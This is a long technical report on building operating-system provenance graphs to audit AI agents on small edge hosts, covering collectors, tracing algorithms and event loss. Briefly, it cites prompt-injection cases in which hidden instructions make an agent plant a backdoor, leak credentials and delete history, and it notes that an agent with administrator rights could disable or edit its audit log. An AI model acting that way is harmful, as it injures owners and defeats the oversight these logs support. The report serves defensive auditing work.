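# Operating-system provenance graphs as an audit trail for AI agents on edge and resource-limited hosts

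## AI agents on small hosts and the records they leave

An operating system can log which programs ran on a computer, which files they touched and which network addresses they contacted. Linking those entries by cause and time produces a provenance graph, which an investigator can use to trace an event back to its source, such as a deleted folder to the program that deleted it. Security researchers developed these graphs to reconstruct break-ins. The graphs could also be used to audit AI agents, which run commands and change files on a computer whose owner may later need to know what they did. Some of those computers are now very small, with little memory to spare for logging and sometimes no network connection.

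### Models, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text, outputs text and stops. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and using tools, which requires additional software called a harness. The harness calls the model, carries out the action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. Anthropic describes its coding agent the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

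The word "harness" has competing meanings, including the test rigs that grade agents, and de Macedo (2026) tried to define it in *What makes a harness a harness*. Under that definition, a harness runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model an interface to an outside environment, decides what enters the model's context, and has at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. The interface matters most for an audit trail because it turns the model's text into actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model can express an intent to use a tool, but the harness has to execute the call.

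A tool call is a model's structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact a service, usually written in JSON, a text format of named fields. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five models of under two billion parameters on 100 tool-call tasks each, under each of two settings for generating text. In one task, the correct call to a calculator tool was `{"tool":"calculate","parameters":{"expression":"12+18/3"}}`. Of the 1,000 replies, 5 were valid JSON as written. A parser that discarded the surrounding text made many of the others usable, and the best model then got 79% of its calls right.

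Those are old models with no special training for the job, so the scores are weak evidence of what a good agent can do today. The machine runs whatever the harness's parser produces from the model's reply, so even a perfect copy of the replies would not be a record of the actions.

### From a reply to a running process

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware directly. A process is a running program with its own memory. A file is a named store of data. A socket is an endpoint through which a process sends and receives data, usually over a network. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process.

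Suppose an agent on a Raspberry Pi must back up a week of sensor readings. The model's reply contains a call to the shell tool (a shell is a program that reads and runs typed commands) with the argument `sh backup.sh`. The harness extracts the call and checks it against any permissions the owner has set. It then creates a child process with a system call from the `fork` family, and the child uses another system call, `execve`, to replace the harness's code with the shell. The shell opens `backup.sh` and runs the commands in it.

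One line starts `tar`, which opens the readings and writes them into an archive. The next starts `curl`, which opens a socket, connects to a remote server and uploads the archive. Each process ends with an exit code, by convention zero for success. The harness collects the code and any printed text and passes both to the model. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for coding agents on a workstation: parse the request, fork a subprocess, collect the result and return it.

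Some tool calls never start a process. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people host themselves and talk to through messaging apps, handles file reads and web fetches inside the harness and forwards other calls for execution on the host, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). An in-process file read still reaches the kernel as a system call, but it appears under the harness's process name, mixed in with the files the harness opens for its own housekeeping.

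Since all these steps go through the kernel, software attached to the kernel can record them. This software is called the collector, and the time-ordered list of events it writes is the audit log. Linux has its own audit facility, and many newer collectors use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The kernel first verifies that each program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, so a faulty collector should not crash the machine. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF on a server to watch a coding agent from outside, hooking the start of each process and system calls such as `openat2` (open a file) and `connect` (contact an address).

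### What counts as an edge host

An edge host is a computer close to where data is generated, such as a gateway or a single-board computer, with limited processing power, memory, storage or connectivity. *Accelerating Local LLMs on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices via Distributed Prompt Caching* (2026) ran language models on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, which is near the low end with 512 MB of memory. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) tested an M5Stack module with two processor cores and 1 GB of memory for general use ($99.90), a Raspberry Pi 5 with four cores and 8 GB ($222.75), and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano kit with six cores and 8 GB shared between the processor and the graphics chip ($304.78).

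All of these run Linux, and a provenance graph of the kind described here requires an operating system with processes and files. The Arduino UNO Q, however, pairs its Linux-capable processor with a microcontroller, a much simpler chip that drives motors and reads sensors in real time. A collector in the Linux kernel can record messages to the microcontroller, but it cannot observe the program running there.

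The model is the most resource-intensive part of an agent, but it doesn't have to run on the board. Raspberry Pi's OpenClaw guide describes installing the harness on a Raspberry Pi 5 and giving it a key to OpenAI's service, so the model ran in a data centre. The guide also covers running PicoClaw, a slimmed-down agent, on a Pi Zero 2 W. PicoClaw (2026) advertises memory use under 10 MB on $10 hardware, which leaves no room for a language model inside the program.

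Some harnesses need more memory. On a workstation, Zheng and colleagues measured Claude Code using about 185 MB before its tools did anything, which would be more than a third of a Pi Zero 2 W's memory. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB. Those software-engineering tasks are more demanding than switching a pump on and off, but any collector on a small board still has to fit in the memory the agent leaves free.

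Running the model locally is also possible. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5 with no network connection. Their system answered questions from stored documents and used no tools, so it shows that the models fit on the device but not how well an agent would work there. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) presents an on-device model for agents and includes an OpenClaw prompt with tools for reading, writing and executing. But 30 billion parameters take up about 15 GB even at four bits each, nearly twice the memory of the Pi 5 in *Cloud to Edge*.

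Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also sort deployments into five regimes, from permanently cloud-connected to air-gapped, meaning no physical link to outside networks. In the two best-connected regimes, the device can call a hosted model, either routinely or as a fallback, while the other three require a local model. A connection that carries prompts out could also carry log entries out, so a device that needs a local model may also have to store its logs locally.

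The choice between a hosted and a local model mainly affects which connections appear in the system log. With a hosted model, the log shows the harness connecting to the provider's servers, but encryption hides the text from an ordinary collector. With a local model, the harness typically connects to another process on the same board. In the *Cloud to Edge* set-up, this was Ollama, a program that serves local models. `tar` and `curl` would leave the same traces in both cases.

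Examples of agents on such hardware have piled up during 2026, mostly from vendors and enthusiasts:

- In February, Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) described OpenClaw working overnight on a Jetson AGX Orin, a larger board in the same NVIDIA family.
- In March, the developer David Groom showed an OpenClaw-based framework on the Arduino UNO Q, with several units each keeping its own context. The company recounted this in September in Arduino's *How little does an AI agent need* (2026), where it also pitched its VENTUNO Q board as a home for both the agent and a local model.
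- In September, the industry benchmark MLPerf v6.1 tested multi-turn agent runs on edge hardware, as Daws (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1*.

In a separate tutorial, Raspberry Pi suggests tasks such as reading a soil sensor every hour and running a pump for three seconds, or scanning the home network every ten minutes and sending an email about any unknown device. These examples show that people can leave agents running on small boards, using hardware that costs a few hundred dollars or less, but they don't show how many people do.

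### Two records of one run

One author with a Jetson woke up to a message from an agent about what it had done and where it was stuck. The message is the agent's own account, and the harness's log is a more detailed one.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) identified what OpenClaw leaves on disk. They ran it in a Debian virtual machine, imaged the disk after each action and compared successive images. The most informative record was the session transcript, a file with one JSON entry per line. An entry for a tool call contains the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments. A later entry repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a time, and for shell commands it may include the duration and exit code. The transcript contains only the reasoning that the model's provider returned, which for some leading models is a summary.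 OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, and its clean-up routine deletes those older than 24 hours.

Here is how the backup would look in each record, assuming that the collector captures process starts, file opens and connections:

| Part of the run | Harness's log | Operating system's log |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | Full text | Nothing |
| The decision to run the script | Tool call, plus any reasoning the provider returned | Nothing |
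| The command `sh backup.sh` | Tool name, argument, exit code | Start of a shell, with its parent process and arguments |
| The work of the script | Whatever it printed | `tar` and `curl` starting, each file opened, the server's address |

If the agent had written `backup.sh` itself a few steps earlier, the transcript would also contain the script's text. That text still wouldn't show what happened when the script ran, because a line may fail or the script may take an unexpected branch.

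Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a semantic gap. In their example, an application monitor records a successful "execute script" call, while a system monitor records a `bash` process writing to a file. Neither record shows that a hidden instruction on a web page has led an agent assigned a refactoring job to plant a backdoor.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to summarise some GitHub issues. Hidden instructions in one issue cause the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to a stranger and delete the repository's history, all with the developer's own privileges. The logs show a series of ordinary-looking tool calls. A system log would identify the credentials file and the receiving address, but it would not show that the developer never wanted any of this.

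The word "provenance" can also cause confusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "execution provenance" for a graph built from the agent's side, with prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs and claims as its nodes. The provenance graphs in this report have processes, files and network endpoints as nodes, and a collector can gather the events for them without help from the harness.

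### The argument for the system log

That independence is the main attraction. The harness writes its own log, and the harness is part of what an investigator may need to check. In their survey Wang and colleagues found little reporting of agent traces with protection against tampering. A collector outside the harness would be a second writer, a party that keeps its own record of the same run. Whether that record deserves trust depends on six premises:

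1. The collector can observe the kinds of action that the agent takes (coverage).
2. Every event that it should observe reaches the stored log (completeness).
3. The device can bear the cost in processor time, memory and storage (affordability).
4. Nobody, the agent included, changes the log afterwards (integrity).
5. An investigator can link an event to the agent and the tool call that produced it (attribution).
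6. An investigator can find the relevant events and make sense of them (readability).

If all six premises hold, the system log is a reliable record of what the agent did on the host. Few would dispute that inference, but the premises are more open to question, and each can fail on its own.

A collector's coverage is limited to its own host. In the Raspberry Pi guide, the agent logs in to a second Pi over SSH, a protocol for remote commands, and builds a wedding photo booth there. A collector on the first board would capture the SSH process and its connection but miss every file the agent created on the second. The record's integrity is also uncertain, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to stop the collector or edit its output, and the record would then no longer be independent of the agent. The number of events can also make the record hard to read. In tests by Zheng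 and colleagues, a single staged attack produced 521 events, which their software merged into 37. An always-on agent would generate many times that.

The premises also conflict, because the easiest way to lower logging overhead is to record less, which reduces coverage or completeness. Small boards have the strongest reason to do this. Failure can also be partial. A log that cannot distinguish the agent's file reads from the harness's may still prove when a folder was removed and which process removed it.

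There is little direct evidence for testing the premises for an agent on a small board. AgentSight ran on a server, the AgentCgroup measurements come from a 24-core workstation, and the OpenClaw forensics used a virtual machine. Most measurements of logging on very small devices involve no agent.

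## How audit events become a provenance graph

A collector writes events in the order they happen, so two related events, such as one program writing a file and another reading it an hour later, can end up thousands of lines apart. A provenance graph connects them. The graph is simple to build, and most of the difficulty comes from a single assumption about what a process does with the data it has read.

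### Events and edges

An event e = (s, a, o, t) has four parts: a subject s that acts, an action a, an object o that the action affects, and a time t. The subject is normally a process, and the object can be a file, a network endpoint or another process. For example, (`curl`, write, `site.sh`, 4) means that `curl` wrote to the file `site.sh` at time 4. The survey *Threat detection and investigation with system-level provenance graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same four parts.

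The graph is G = (V, E), where V contains one node for each process, file and endpoint in the log, and E contains one edge for each event. An edge (u, v, a, t) means that something may have passed from u to v through action a at time t. *PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) gives essentially this definition and adds details to the nodes, such as a process's command line. Two nodes can share many edges. A program that writes to a file 500 times produces 500 edges unless a later step merges them.

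Edges follow the data, whoever started the action. A process is the subject of both a read and a write, but the data moves in opposite directions:

- A read points from the file to the process, and a write points from the process to the file.
- Receiving from the network points from the endpoint to the process, and sending points the other way.
- Creating a process points from parent to child, because the child exists on the parent's initiative and starts with data from the parent's memory.

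King (2006), in *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System Level Information Flow*, calls the two ends of an edge the source and the sink. Building the graph requires converting each event's subject and object into a source and a sink, a step that is easy to skip. Li and colleagues' formal rule links two events when the object of the earlier one is the subject of the later one. If one process writes a file and another reads it, the file is the object of both events, so a literal reading of the rule would miss the most common kind of link. When edges follow the data, the file is the sink of the write and the source of the read, so the two events connect.

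Process numbers and file names are also poor identifiers for nodes, since Linux reuses process numbers and people rename files. King identifies a process by its number plus a version. For a file, King uses the device, the inode number (the file system's internal number for the file) and a version, so a renamed file stays the same node.

### Eleven events on a small board

Suppose an owner asks an agent on a single-board computer for a report on a site's equipment. The agent's harness starts a shell, and the shell starts `curl` to download a script. The shell then runs the script inside its own process, without starting a new one. Later, cron, the Linux scheduler, starts a program that uploads the report.

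| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness creates a shell | harness → shell |
| 2 | The shell creates `curl` | shell → `curl` |
| 3 | `curl` receives data from a download server | download server → `curl` |
| 4 | `curl` writes `site.sh` | `curl` → `site.sh` |
| 5 | The shell reads `site.sh` and starts running it | `site.sh` → shell |
| 6 | The shell reads `site.conf`, a configuration file | `site.conf` → shell |
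| 7 | The shell writes `report.txt` | shell → `report.txt` |
| 8 | The shell reads `device.key`, a private key | `device.key` → shell |
| 9 | cron creates `uploader` | cron → `uploader` |
| 10 | `uploader` reads `report.txt` | `report.txt` → `uploader` |
| 11 | `uploader` sends data to an upload server | `uploader` → upload server |

A real log would also record the libraries each program loads and many other routine events. Even this short version would give the owner reason to worry that a private key left the machine, because the shell that wrote the uploaded report also read the key.

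### Tracing backward from the upload

King's algorithm for backward tracing starts from one suspicious object, the detection point, and reads the log from the end. Every object in the growing graph carries a time threshold, which is the latest moment at which an event could still have mattered. In slightly simplified form:

```
add the detection point, with the time of the suspicion as its threshold
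for each event, from latest to earliest:
    if its sink is in the graph and its time is before the sink's threshold:
        if its source is not in the graph:
            add the source, with the event's time as its threshold
        add the edge from source to sink
```

Because the log runs backward, an object first joins the graph through the latest event in which it could have mattered. Its threshold never needs to rise after that. Here is the run from the upload server, with a threshold of 12:

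| Event | Time condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 < 12 (upload server) | Add `uploader`, threshold 11 |
| 10 | 10 < 11 (`uploader`) | Add `report.txt`, threshold 10 |
| 9 | 9 < 11 (`uploader`) | Add cron, threshold 9 |
| 8 | The shell is not in the graph yet | Skip |
| 7 | 7 < 10 (`report.txt`) | Add the shell, threshold 7 |
| 6 | 6 < 7 (shell) | Add `site.conf`, threshold 6 |
| 5 | 5 < 7 (shell) | Add `site.sh`, threshold 5 |
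| 4 | 4 < 5 (`site.sh`) | Add `curl`, threshold 4 |
| 3 | 3 < 4 (`curl`) | Add the download server, threshold 3 |
| 2 | 2 < 4 (`curl`) | Add the edge; the shell is already there |
| 1 | 1 < 7 (shell) | Add the harness, threshold 1 |

The key file is the only node left out, because the shell read `device.key` at time 8, after it had written the report at time 7. Ignoring the times would wrongly include the key, since the arrows lead from `device.key` to the shell, the report, `uploader` and then the server. In general, a node u can have influenced a node d before time T only if a chain of edges leads from u to d with times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ < T.

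So if the log is complete, the upload did not carry the key. A second, unlogged write to the report between events 8 and 10 would overturn that conclusion, and real logs sometimes miss events.

The graph can also depend on how a program writes a file. A process can map a file into its memory and then change the file without further system calls. King therefore assumes that the process may touch the file at any moment from the mapping until the process exits. For an event that lasts from x to y, the test is whether x comes before the sink's threshold t, and the source's threshold becomes the smaller of t and y. Suppose the shell had mapped `report.txt` for writing at time 7 and was still running at time 10. The shell's threshold would then be 10 instead of 7, event 8 would pass the test, and the key would join the graph, even though the agent might have done exactly the same thing in both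 cases.

On a real machine, a backward trace discards most of the log. King left a Linux computer open to attackers and detected one break-in from an altered login program. The log for the 24 hours analyzed held 1,204,166 events. The trace kept 9,825 of them, under 1%, but that is still far too many to read comfortably.

### Tracing forward from the download

Forward tracing reads the log from the beginning and adds an event's sink to the graph if the source is already there and the event happened after the source's threshold. Starting from the download server just before time 3, it keeps events 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 11, and reaches `curl`, the script, the shell, the report, `uploader` and the upload server. It leaves out event 2 because the shell created `curl` before any data had arrived.

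The key file is missing from this trace as well, but here that is not reassuring, because the downloaded script may well have contained the command that read the key. A read points from the file to the process, so a forward trace follows where the script's data could have gone and leaves out the files that the script told the shell to open. Those files are a large part of what the owner needs to know after an agent runs an untrusted script, so the investigator also has to list what each affected process read after the trace reached it, here events 6 and 8. A forward trace from the key is somewhat reassuring because it stops at the shell, which neither wrote nor sent anything afterwards.

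Investigators usually combine the two directions. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models*, define the part of the graph worth investigating as the union of the forward and backward traces from an alert. The contents of that union depend heavily on the alert. In these eleven events, the union includes the key if the alert is about the shell and is raised after event 8, but omits it if the alert is about the upload.

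### Versions instead of clocks

The example contains a loop, because the shell created `curl`, `curl` wrote the script, and the shell read the script. Read literally, these events make the shell one of its own causes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, defines a provenance graph as acyclic, or without such loops. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to remove them, which is to replace each object with a series of versions.

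*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, a collector built for cloud machines. CamFlow starts a new version of an object whenever information flows into it. The shell would be version 1 at its creation, version 2 after reading the script, version 3 after the configuration file and version 4 after the key. The report comes from version 3 and the key leads only to version 4, so no path connects the key to the report. Tracing information now requires only following arrows, without comparing times, but the graph has more nodes.

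### Possible influence and proven flow

If the log is complete and no time-ordered path joins two nodes, then no data passed between them by any route that the collector covers. A path is weaker evidence because it shows only that data may have passed. The collector recorded that the shell read `site.conf` at time 6 and wrote the report at time 7, but not what the shell did in memory in between. The script might have copied a line from the configuration file into the report, used the file to choose a date format, or ignored it.

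The graph treats every output of a process as dependent on every input the process has had so far, even, as King says, if the process no longer uses what it read. This is a sensible default for investigating an intrusion, where checking a harmless file is better than missing a compromised one. It is less suitable for auditing an agent, because the owner may want to accuse the agent of something or clear it, and can't do either by showing only that an input could have influenced an output.

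Some events also give much more influence than others. An intruder who changes a program's file can do almost anything that the user who runs the program can do. Creating a new filename in a shared folder gives very little control. Yet a process that lists `/tmp` would in principle depend on every process that has created, renamed or deleted a file there. King's main experiments tracked only what he called high-control events, such as writing files and creating processes.

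Proving that data flowed from one place to another requires following it through the processor instruction by instruction, a method called taint tracking. King put the slowdown at about 2,500%, compared with 9% for operating-system logging. Fifteen years later, Li and colleagues reported a smaller slowdown for fine-grained methods, between 2 and 10 times. Even a twofold slowdown would be hard to justify on a board that can barely hold the harness.

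### Dependency explosion

Suppose the harness keeps the same shell open all day, and the shell had read 200 other files before event 5. All 200 reads happened before time 7, so the backward trace from the upload would include all of those files and whatever produced them, even though the report may depend on only two of them. This spread of false links through a long-running process is called dependency explosion, and it gets worse the longer the process runs.

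*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a user who visited 11 websites in Firefox and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, leaving the browser and email client open throughout. One email contained a link to a trojan. Tracing back from the trojan led to Firefox and then to 225 connections, any of which might have delivered the file.

Firefox hands file writes to a separate thread, which performs them later. Between the visit to the bad page and the write, 21 harmless connections had been active, so choosing the connection closest in time to the write would have picked one to Google instead of the one to the bad page.

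The main remedy is execution partitioning, which divides a long-running process into units of work. *ProTracer* (2016) states the rule that an output then depends only on earlier inputs in the same unit. Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, treats each pass through a program's main event loop as a unit, since one pass usually handles one request, message or click. They found such a loop in all 94 long-running Linux programs they examined. In the trojan case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and kept the email responsible. Across three staged attacks, its graphs were about 41 times smaller on average, and the programs ran less than 1.4% slower.

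In the example, a marker at the start of each task would put the 200 earlier files in other units, so the trace would exclude those files.

### What partitioning asks of a program

An ordinary kernel collector has no record of a program's loops, so the program has to report where each unit begins. BEEP can add this reporting without source code, but it needs training runs. It monitors the program during sample tasks, finds the loops, and modifies the program file so that the program reports each new unit.

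It must also find the places where one unit passes work to another through memory, such as a queue of requests in a web server. Anything the training runs leave out can break the trail. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues had not pressed Firefox's "Go back" button during training, and their trace broke off at a page from which the user had gone back several times.

One pass through a loop can also be the wrong size for a unit. The main loop of Transmission, a file-sharing program, runs once a second, so a single download becomes thousands of units. Ma and colleagues ask a developer to mark the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab. Most programs in their tests needed only two or three marks for each way of dividing the work, but this method requires the source code and a rebuild of the program. *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) finds the units by analysing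 the program's code without running it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes other methods that infer units from the messages a program already writes to its own log.

Many of the programs that an agent starts, such as `tar` and `curl`, finish in seconds. Lee and colleagues expect little trouble from short-running programs because the whole run is usually one unit. It is less clear how well BEEP would handle an agent's shells. In Bash, BEEP found one unit loop and no memory links between units that it needed to track. But a script can read a value into a variable in one command and write it out in the next, so splitting the run at every command could remove a real dependency. An agent can also write or install a new program at any time, and nobody will have trained BEEP on it.

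The harness is the hardest case. It runs for days in an obvious loop, with one pass per tool call, but the output of earlier calls usually stays in the model's context, so a command can depend on a file the agent read ten calls earlier. Agents need their own propagation rules, because treating each call as independent would delete that link, and treating the harness as a single process would link every output to every earlier input.

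### System provenance and workflow provenance

Both applications and operating systems can record provenance. A scientific workflow program might record that a chart came from a certain dataset by way of a normalisation step, while the operating system would record that one process read one file and wrote another. The workflow record is far easier to understand because it describes the purpose of each step, but it includes only the steps the developer chose to report. System provenance, the operating system's record, covers programs that nobody planned for, including an intruder's, but it doesn't identify a step as normalisation.

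W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for provenance, can describe either kind. It has three types of node: entities (data), activities (things that transform data) and agents (people or organisations responsible). CamFlow applies these terms to the kernel, treating files and network packets as entities, processes as activities, and users and groups as agents.

PROV's relations run from effect to cause, as in "the report was generated by the shell", so their arrows point the opposite way from those in the tables above. The term "agent" in PROV also doesn't mean an AI agent. If the harness runs under its owner's account, CamFlow's graph will show a process acting for the owner and won't mark the AI as a separate party.

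A harness's log resembles workflow provenance in its strengths and in its dependence on the program that wrote it. Pasquier and colleagues see workflow and system provenance as complementary, and CamFlow lets an application with the right privilege add its own records to the system graph.

### Twenty years of collectors

Provenance in computing began with databases, as a way to find out where a record came from. According to Inam and colleagues, King's BackTracker (2003) was the first system to use it to investigate break-ins. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) presented PASS, a storage system that collected each file's history automatically, so people no longer had to keep notes in a separate database.

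Two approaches appeared in 2012. SPADE can rebuild a graph from the flat logs that an operating system already produces, which is convenient, but Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018) warn in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* that it is harder to make sure such a graph is complete or correct. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) instead collects events inside the kernel, through the Linux Security Modules hooks, the points at which the kernel checks whether an access is allowed. It records from early in the kernel's start-up until shutdown, including the kernel's own actions, which involve no system call.

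Bates, Tian and colleagues then built Linux Provenance Modules, a general framework that also protects the capture process from attack. CamFlow followed in 2017, partly because two of its authors, who had worked on PASS and Linux Provenance Modules, had struggled to keep up with new operating system releases and eventually declared both systems unmaintainable.

In 2015 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started Transparent Computing, a four-year programme that staged attacks on monitored machines and released the recordings. These recordings remain the standard test data. All 13 datasets in PIDSMaker, Bilot and colleagues' 2026 toolkit for detecting intrusions in provenance graphs, come from Transparent Computing or its successor, OpTC.

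The toolkit is meant for servers, and its makers recommend at least 100 GB of memory for the smallest datasets, roughly 200 times what a Pi Zero 2 W has. Plain tracing needs far fewer resources and does not have to happen on the board, because King's graph builder can run on any computer that has a copy of the log.

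## What the log fails to record

An action can be missing from a log either because the collector cannot observe that kind of action, which limits its coverage, or because it observes the action but loses the event before it reaches the disk, which is a failure of completeness. For example, a collector that hooks only file operations will miss every network connection, regardless of load. If it also hooks connections but loses half its events under load, it will miss some connections unpredictably.

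An investigator can mostly work out a collector's coverage from its list of hooks, but someone has to measure its completeness, because that varies with the machine, the workload and the time.

### The claim that nothing goes unobserved

A process needs the kernel to open a file, start another process or send a packet, so the kernel looks like the one place where a collector could observe everything. Zheng and colleagues, who ran the eBPF monitor AgentSight on a server, claim that with monitoring at the kernel, "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved".

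The kernel handles all of those actions, but a collector records only the ones it hooks, and AgentSight hooks only some system calls. It also filters events inside the kernel, keeping only those from the agent's process and its descendants. This greatly reduces the volume, but in the earlier equipment report example, cron started `uploader`, and cron is not a descendant of the harness. AgentSight's filter would therefore have discarded the upload, the part of the run the owner had most reason to worry about.

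*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by marking files as well as processes. When a process in the agent's tree writes to a file, the file gets a mark, and any process that later reads the file gets the mark too, whoever started it. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated script on the same host then had the file read. Each of the collector's two versions linked the two in all 30 runs, on both an x86 machine and an eight-core Arm edge machine. However, the marks are kept in the kernel's memory, so they disappear at a reboot and may disappear when memory runs very short. That is likely to happen on a small board whose harness takes up most of the memory.

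Recording every process on the host avoids the filtering problem, but the collector's designers still have to choose which system calls to record. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) counts 407 system calls in Linux 6.14. The collector presented in *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) hooks about 80 of them, and another collector in the comparison hooks only nine points in the kernel. Many calls move no data between processes and files, so a short list isn't necessarily a fault. But none of the call-based systems that Houssel and colleagues studied had checked whether its list was long enough to produce a complete graph.

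They prefer the Linux Security Modules hooks, where the kernel checks permissions, partly because there are fewer of them (265). It is also unclear whether those hooks are sufficient. An earlier check of Linux 4.3 found several kinds of data transfer that did not pass through any of them, and kernel developers have since added only some of the missing hooks.

The right list of system calls to log also depends on the processor. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) adapts eAudit to Pixel phones, which have Arm processors. It reports that 19 of the calls eAudit hooks on x86 machines don't exist there, and adds two newer ones, for a total of 64. Raspberry Pi boards also use Arm processors, so an owner can't copy an x86 server's list onto one unchanged.

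### Actions that leave little or nothing in a host log

A host log does not record what a process does in its own memory between system calls. If the model runs on the board, the log therefore omits everything the model computes to reach its decision.

Most collectors also leave out the data that programs read and write. eAudit records all of a system call's arguments except this data. The log can therefore show that `curl` wrote to `site.sh`, but not which commands the script contained. If the agent deletes the script, the investigator has to find a copy elsewhere.

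Most network traffic is also unreadable, because programs normally encrypt their data before handing it to the kernel. AgentSight recovers the text by hooking the program's encryption library, which works only for programs that use a library it can hook.

A harder limit is that the log does not record work done on remote machines. An agent can call a tool server over the network, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that local evidence can establish the call and the connection but not what the server did in response. Suppose an agent asks a remote booking service to cancel a delivery. The board's log will contain a connection to the service, but it would look much the same if the agent had only asked for the delivery time. The same limit applies to a hosted model, because its processes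 run in the provider's data centre.

A log may omit the content of a request even when the request goes to another program on the same device. An Android app sends a text message by passing a request to a system service through Binder, Android's channel for messages between processes. A system-call log records this as a generic `ioctl` call on `/dev/binder`, without the phone number or the text. Althaus and colleagues recovered these details by capturing the message in the kernel and decoding it with a table of method names and argument types extracted from the phone beforehand. In a case study, they reconstructed ten security-relevant actions, including sending a text message. The approach needs a decoder for each message format, and Linux services on a small board use their own formats.

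Agent-Warden covers processes and regular files, but Cui and colleagues say that it doesn't yet cover network connections, memory-mapped files, some asynchronous input and output, or several channels between local processes. It also doesn't record failed operations. That is the right choice for a provenance graph, since a refused read moves no data, and Houssel and colleagues argue for it too. But it seems like a real loss when auditing an agent, because an owner would surely want to know that the agent had tried to open `device.key`, even if the kernel refused.

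### How events get lost on the way to the disk

When a program makes a hooked call, the collector's code in the kernel writes a short record into a buffer. A separate logging program empties the buffer and writes the records to a file. The buffer can absorb a short burst, but it fills up if records keep arriving faster than the logging program removes them. The collector must then discard new records, overwrite old ones or make the monitored programs wait. Ftrace, a tracer that comes with Linux, overwrites old records without warning, according to Althaus and colleagues.

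A bigger buffer mostly postpones the problem. eAudit's main buffer holds 16 MB, and its records averaged 17 bytes in one test. If a million more records arrive each second than the logger can remove, the buffer fills in about one second. With records of 850 bytes, the average for Linux's own audit service, auditd, it would fill in about 20 milliseconds.

A collector can also lose events when the kernel passes them to the logger. On a 12-core machine, Sekar and colleagues estimated that adding a message to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the logger took 2.9. Doing both for every call takes 3.7 microseconds, which limits the collector to roughly 270,000 calls a second, while busy programs on several cores can make millions. eAudit instead gathers 100 records on each core, sends them as one message, and wakes the logger for every eighth message, which cuts the time per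 call to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.012 microseconds. eAudit lost up to 60% of events in some tests with this batching turned off, but none with batches of 18 or more.

### Measured losses

Measuring loss requires knowing how many events the log should contain. Sekar and colleagues therefore used programs that make a predictable number of system calls, such as a simulated mail server that creates and deletes many files, and a script that repeatedly runs `echo`. They ran the first tests on a two-core machine with 8 GB of memory, using a single thread to avoid overloading the collectors, and then moved to a 12-core machine with 16 GB and seven workloads.

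| Collector | Machine and workload | Events lost |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | 2 cores, mail server | About 66% |
| ProvBPF | 2 cores, mail server | About 98% |
| auditd | 2 cores, mail server and `echo` script | None, but the work took 5 to 8 times as long |
| sysdig | 12 cores, seven workloads | From almost none to over 95% |
| Tracee and Tetragon | 12 cores, mail server | About 90% |
| eAudit | 12 cores, seven workloads | None |

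Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, kept up with compiling the Linux kernel, which is mostly computation, and did worst on programs that constantly read and wrote data. On the two-core machine, it captured everything once the researchers slowed the workload to about a third of its normal speed, which suggests that the problem was the event rate rather than any particular kind of event.

The eAudit team tested its own collector, but Houssel and colleagues later got the same result. They ran 50,000 network connections, file writes or process starts on a 24-core host and counted how many appeared in each log. eAudit lost no events, while the four tools that build a provenance graph as they run (CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE) lost between 90% and 100% in most workloads. The highest figures may include events that a tool never hooked, since the count doesn't separate these from dropped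 events. Still, eAudit writes a plain stream of events and leaves the graph for later, which looks like the better approach on a small board.

These workloads are much more intense than most of what an agent does. An agent that installs packages or runs a test suite might cause an overflow, because those jobs start many processes and touch thousands of files within a few minutes, but one that reads a soil sensor every hour will not.

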